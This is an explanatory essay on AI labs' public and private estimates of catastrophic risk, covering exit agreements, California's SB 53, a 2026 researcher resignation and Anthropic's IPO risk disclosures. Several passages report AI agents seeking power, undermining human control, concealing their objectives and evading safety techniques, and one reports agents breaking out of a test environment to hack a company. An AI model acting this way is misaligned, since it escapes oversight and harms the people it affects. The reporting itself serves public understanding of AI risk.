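The agreement covered disparaging statements about OpenAI. A former employee could probably have given a p(doom) for AI in general, but giving the chance of a catastrophe caused by OpenAI's own models would have been riskier. The terms applied to people who had left, so they can't explain why the company itself published no figure. They give former employees an excuse for their silence, but they strengthen the charge that OpenAI was evasive, because the company had arranged for that silence and for the arrangement to stay secret.

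The contract may have mattered less than it seems. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed it and couldn't recall the financial threat ever affecting a decision. In Barnes's experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements, labs' informal powers and researchers' wish to look like neutral experts all did more to discourage criticism. Labs could, for example, become less keen to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.

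Piper also reported that the overwhelming majority of people who received a release email made no immediate public comment. One person who wanted to announce the release first asked OpenAI for permission, because it didn't clearly cover the clause that kept the agreement secret. Silence didn't reliably show who was under contract, and it is probably no more reliable for identifying who privately has a high p(doom).

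Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June. According to the full text, which Saunders attached to the Senate testimony, AI companies hold substantial non-public information about "the risk levels of different kinds of harm" and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. The employees ask the companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.

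### What candour costs a lab

Labs also have a commercial reason to stay quiet, which a commenter under Barnett's post illustrated with a hypothetical. Suppose OpenAI announces a 10% chance that the AGI it develops will kill over a billion people, while Meta continues to call such talk fearmongering and says its own systems will benefit humanity. Businesses can buy similar chatbots from either company, but OpenAI's customers would now have to explain why they chose a supplier that gives such a warning, so some would go to Meta. In the worst case, regulators would also focus on OpenAI and treat Meta more lightly.

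In this example, OpenAI loses business only because it gave an estimate and Meta didn't, even though neither company's technology has become more dangerous. Even a lab that would like every estimate to be public therefore has a reason to wait for the others. One commenter proposed that labs publish simultaneously, which would leave customers with no silent competitor to switch to. The commenter noted that there might be antitrust problems, but nobody in the discussion explained them. Presumably the worry is about rivals agreeing on what to tell their customers. A law requiring every lab to publish by the same date would avoid the need for an agreement.

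Simultaneous release solves only part of the problem. It protects OpenAI from a rival that privately agrees with it about the risk and would otherwise keep quiet. But Meta, in the example, may sincerely think the risk is negligible. It would then publish a figure near zero on the same day, and customers could still switch to it.

Another commenter doubted that publishing would do the labs much harm. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had already discussed their fears in interviews, while Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed such fears, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had visibly suffered. The commenter didn't see why a statement on an obscure page of a website would do more harm than a chief executive's interview. The lack of visible harm is decent evidence against a catastrophic loss of business, though nobody can observe the contracts a company failed to win. Customers may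 also find it easier to dismiss an interview as one person's opinion than to dismiss an official company estimate.

The commenter also asked for any precedent of a company being regulated more strictly than its rivals because it had said the industry needed rules, and nobody offered one. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, gives frontier developers earning under $500 million lighter reporting duties. Because that threshold is based on revenue, admitting to a high p(doom) wouldn't move a lab across it.

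### The public or a few auditors

A lab that publishes an estimate also has to deal with people who misunderstand it. Habryka has argued that organisations make a mistake when they try to be accountable to "the public" in general. In his account, someone misreads a statement, so the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstandings, until everything goes through a public relations department that cares little whether anyone ends up with accurate beliefs. He would rather have a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, examine an organisation's actions closely, ideally where a wider audience can watch.

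The first step of that spiral has already happened to Christiano. Someone else's tweet presented his estimate of a ruined future as a 50% chance of everyone dying. He responded by explaining himself further, but unlike a lab, he had no customers to lose. One reader raised a similar worry in 2023, when forum writers first asked labs for a position on pausing. The reader expected labs to write statements to reassure investors, and feared that a lab would then stick to its statement even if it made no sense.

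Auditors are better placed than the public to judge confidential evidence. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, drew on internal data that the public can't see. The difficulty is deciding who chooses the auditors. In a discussion of how labs should make high-risk decisions, one participant said they would be fairly happy with a decision to continue if academics around the world had read the safety case and only a small, unreasonable-seeming minority objected. If the only experts who had seen it were company employees and about ten advisers picked by the government, the participant would suspect that the people making the decision were the villains.

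Habryka himself warns that a group can be too small, or too close to the organisation in outlook, to notice when its actions contradict its stated beliefs. Using auditors also doesn't address the complaint that people bearing a risk have a right to know about it. Auditors could still help by telling the public whether a lab's statements match what they saw inside.

### California's penalty for false statements

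A forum commenter objected that SB 53 could discourage candour, because if a lab can get into trouble for false statements about catastrophic risk, its safest course is to say nothing about that risk in interviews or blog posts. The pressure to stay silent would be greatest when the lab's honest view contradicted prevailing opinion, as some people's views did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were also "reasonable under the circumstances". The state's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously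 injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage.

The ban seems to cover only some of the invented figures on a page that a commenter drafted in 2023. The page gives a 3% chance that the lab's own AI kills over a billion people within five years. That figure concerns the lab's models, so the ban would apply if it were misleading. The 10% figure for everyone's AI mostly concerns other companies' models and seems largely outside the ban. The rule also names the developer, so an employee speaking personally looks safer than a company publishing an official estimate.

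The exception protects most honest estimates, but a statement has to be reasonable as well as sincere. It is unclear what counts as a reasonable p(doom), since well-informed people give figures from under 1% to over 90%, and a cautious lawyer might still advise silence. The lab could reduce its legal risk by publishing its reasoning and calling the figure a rough judgement, which would also make the figure more useful. The financial threat is small. According to the Assembly, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A single penalty would therefore be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

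A defender of the law replied that labs can't avoid the subject, because SB 53 makes them publish summaries of their risk frameworks and of their assessments of specific models. The objector granted that this might make the law good overall, but pointed out that nothing obliges a lab to say anything on a podcast. That is correct, and lab leaders have given most of their estimates in podcasts and interviews. But the ban also covers false reassurance. A lab whose leaders privately put the risk from its models at 20% would be in more legal danger if it called that risk negligible than if it published the 20% estimate.

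### Telling evasion from reticence

Outsiders can judge a lab's silence by asking whether the lab says it is withholding something, explains why, and makes public statements that match what its leaders privately believe. A lab could do all three without releasing a number. For example, it could say that its leaders have estimates and consider the risk serious, but that it won't publish the estimates while a rival would use them to win customers. SB 53 applies the same idea to published documents. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, companies may redact these documents but must justify the redactions on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity.

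Nanda does well by this standard, since he said that he holds back in the media and explained why. OpenAI's exit agreements fail it completely, because they hid that anyone was withholding anything. Altman's Senate answer is harder to judge. "Significant harm to the world" could include human extinction, so he didn't contradict his earlier statement. But he gave no sign that he was leaving out the worst of it, and a vague answer to a direct question can mislead people as much as a false one.

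Outsiders have the most trouble checking whether a lab's public statements match its private beliefs. Barnes liked an idea of Christiano's that could help: a lab would mark certain statements as "underlined" and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone can see. If a lab published a risk estimate of 2% and its staff had heard the leadership say 20%, they could post that objection beside the number. Under California law, employees can now report large developers to the authorities for materially false or misleading statements about their AI frameworks, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The public may learn little from these reports, since the state attorney general publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

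## What labs and their staff have disclosed, and what followed

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly complained that lab leaders sound calmer in the press than they do in private. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*).

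*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces the post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear privately.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, added that extinction or something similarly bad was possible within a few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. A third Anthropic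 safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within days Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and, as *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out, published a plan to keep building.

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days.

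The replies are good evidence that the private fear is real, because people still working at Anthropic confirmed it under their own names. They are weaker evidence that anybody had hidden it, since Amodei had publicly given a p(doom) well before, and Coxon said in an interview that serious industry leaders were on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". Much of the gap between private fear and public statements seems to have been in the wording. In 2025 Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly", while Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. Marks's remark suggests a wider gap, since senior staff do most of the talking to journalists, but it is one employee's impression.

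Neel Nanda had once declined to give an interviewer a number and had defended employees' reticence, but that same month he gave one in a video for frominside.ai, the nonprofit Palisade Research's collection of testimonials by current and former lab staff. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". He gave a minimum rather than a single figure, which fits his earlier doubts about false precision.

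### Estimates that can't be compared

The table lists the main figures and dates from labs and people connected with them. It also includes Anthropic's official warning to investors, which contains no figure or date.

| Speaker | Date | Event | By when | Estimate | Personal or institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | cited in September 2026 | A catastrophic outcome (some reports: AI destroys humanity) | not stated | 10–25% | personal |
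| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | not stated | 25% | personal |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within ten years | above 10% | personal |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year; three years | 4%; 15% | personal |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Human extinction | not stated | at least 10% | personal |
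| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | personal |
| OpenAI | by September 2026 | AI able to automate AI research fully | 18 months | "might" | institutional |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | not stated | "could" | institutional |

Hubinger and Nanda both put the risk at 10% or more, but that doesn't show which of them is more worried. Each gave only a minimum, so either one's actual estimate could be 12% or 60%. Their figures also cover different periods. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Nanda's has no end date and would include an extinction in the 2070s.

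The estimates from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are even harder to interpret. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes his 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes the same range as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which most people might survive. His later 25% is ambiguous in the same way. It is well above the minimum given by Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, but that doesn't mean Amodei thinks extinction is more likely than Hubinger does. Amodei could put extinction at 5% and "really, really badly" at 25% without contradicting himself.

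Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, puts the risk at 10–20%. He also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". According to Axios, people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster before takeoff. Both interpretations are reasonable. Even if Hubinger meant only that he couldn't rule out extinction, that would be alarming from the person responsible for preventing it.

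### Christiano's new figures

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

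Christiano thought that once AI can do all AI research, better AI researchers would build still better ones, and that this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than roughly the previous nine years. Labs also train AI agents by reinforcement learning to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had made this danger more than theoretical. If developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

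His all-things-considered estimates, given in a footnote, were 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That leaves 11 points for the second and third years, so he expected those years to be riskier, on average, than the first. As in 2023, he said the numbers expressed his beliefs and didn't come from a precise or stable model.

The newer estimates don't directly replace his 2023 ones. His 22% for AI takeover had no calendar deadline, and he gave no new figure of that kind. If he still held the 22% estimate, and loss of control meant roughly the same thing as takeover, the years after September 2029 would account for only seven percentage points of it.

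The summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If those dates refer to AI powerful enough to take over, and an early arrival is no more dangerous than a late one, multiplying 15% by 22% gives roughly a 3% chance of takeover by 2030. The second assumption probably understates the danger of early AI, so 3% is likely an underestimate. Even so, 15% within three years is a large increase from that, and shorter timelines could account for much of it.

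In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). This sounds higher than his September estimate of 4% but is consistent with it, because 4% is closer to 10% by ratio, though closer to 1% by subtraction. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a run of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems had changed his view, which makes a real increase more likely. But the headline's "about 10%" is firmer than his words. The headline also leads with his seat on the board, although he was speaking as a private citizen and said that he wasn't reporting the board's views.

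He also gave Patel two conditional estimates. If developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much, the risk over the year would be "significantly more than" 10%. If they didn't slow down, there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. Dividing the 10% by this third doesn't give his estimate of the chance that superintelligence would lead to takeover, because the third assumes no slowdown and the 10% doesn't. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that he gave a 50% chance, with no date attached, that things end disastrously if people press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano had also given 50% in 2023, but that estimate was for takeover if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it.

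### What the companies published

The probabilities in the table are all personal estimates, and no lab seems to have published an official probability of catastrophe. Labs have been more willing to publish dates. Anthropic officially forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Because OpenAI said "might", its prediction is open to the same doubt as Anthropic's forecast.

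Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, which under American law meant officially telling investors about the risks to its business. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would word the possibility of ending civilisation. The filing became public on 26 October, and in it Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan, Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that people inside the company share this concern.

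Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which runs to more than 250 pages. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Much of the section covers ordinary matters such as keeping key staff.

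Unlike the web page that a forum commenter drafted in 2023, the warnings about catastrophe that Nolan quotes describe events without giving probabilities or dates. Even so, an outsider trying to estimate the risk would learn more from what Anthropic tells investors than from Amodei's 25%. The company says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that work from within. It also says that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

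Barnett had asked labs to say why they were building AGI and what would make them stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, finds a partial answer. Anthropic says its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it won't slow down on its own, though it would as part of an industry-wide effort. This is a loose condition for slowing down, but Barnett wanted observations that outsiders could verify. The lab in his template also continued because doing so made extinction less likely, not because it would otherwise lose business.

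Mowshowitz also complains that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot". Hubinger wrote about the same danger in three plain sentences. The difference is partly due to the setting, because risk factors describe threats to shareholders. In the passage Ortutay quotes, even a warning that the technology may advance faster than its safety measures ends with regulatory intervention and reputational harm.

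### The charge of fear marketing

Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for a blunder or calculated marketing. Critics cited by VandeHei and Allen say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, uses the term "doom trolling" for AI labs' warnings about the technology they are building. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the labs believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich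 a few shareholders.

The dilemma leaves out the case in Barnett's template, where a lab sincerely thinks the technology could kill everyone but also thinks that withdrawing would make this more likely. That belief may be false or self-serving. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the frominside.ai project, thinks that the companies overstate how far the need to coordinate traps them, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. But people can sincerely hold self-serving beliefs, so continuing to build doesn't prove that a lab's warnings are fake.

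The usual reply to the marketing charge is that Coxon had little financial incentive to promote Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he left the company after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, but telling the world that OpenAI is acting irresponsibly would be an odd way to promote that stake. This is a strong defense of Coxon, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger or Amodei, who stayed at Anthropic.

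The timing and consistency of the estimates are better evidence against the theory that they were meant to help sell shares. Senior figures gave similar estimates long before Anthropic filed to sell shares, and Nanda, who gave one in September, works for a different company. If Anthropic wanted to use extinction to sell shares, it would have emphasized the danger in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played it down. Lawyers may have insisted on that, so this evidence isn't decisive.

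Newport moved away from the marketing explanation after Coxon resigned. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he blames an ideology of technological salvation and says that the companies are "acting outside market interest". If so, they mean what they say, and he objects to their conduct. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could drop the most dangerous kind with almost no effect on projected revenue. Anthropic tells investors nearly the opposite about using AI to improve AI.

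The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a different hostile account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was worried about AI doom long before he joined either lab, and that an organised network helped him get attention, though he grants that the worry "seems heartfelt". If Coxon did bring much of his alarm with him, outsiders can infer less from it about what he saw inside the labs. That would not affect Coxon's report of what colleagues say in private, which several of them backed.

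### Customers and regulators

In 2023 a forum commenter predicted that a lab that admitted to a large risk would lose customers to a rival that kept quiet, and might draw regulators' attention while the rival escaped it. Events in September 2026 partly tested this prediction.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz, using a slightly lower figure, put growth at 45% over three months, which was slow by Anthropic's standards, and thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that the prediction came true. The quarter ended about three weeks after Coxon's post, so any effect would show up in later quarters, and Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, a problem with data retention and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Frightened customers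 also had little reason to switch between the two companies, because Coxon had accused OpenAI too and its leaders had been giving their own warnings. The commentator Gary Marcus called for a boycott of both companies' consumer products.

By then Anthropic had lost one very large customer over a related matter. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns investors that the continuing dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay or give up purchases. A stand on safety can therefore cost a company sales, but this dispute was over limits on what a buyer could do, which matter more to the buyer than a p(doom). A future fall in Anthropic's sales would also have at least two possible explanations, the dispute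 and the company's disclosures about risk.

Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development, and called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. In Britain a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. The commenter was right to expect political attention, but these proposals were aimed at the whole industry and show no sign of singling out Anthropic for its staff's candour while quieter labs faced less pressure.

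It is also unclear whether the warnings caused the reaction. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 lab employees had then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the hack and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, had already made outsiders more willing to listen. Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres, which at least 71% of people in two polls opposed having near them. He notes that people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against Hubinger's 10%.

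The commenter's prediction was about a company announcing a number as its own. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", so customers and senators could treat his figure as one employee's opinion, even though he leads the relevant team. Investors also hadn't yet judged the official warning, because the registration had not taken effect when Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.
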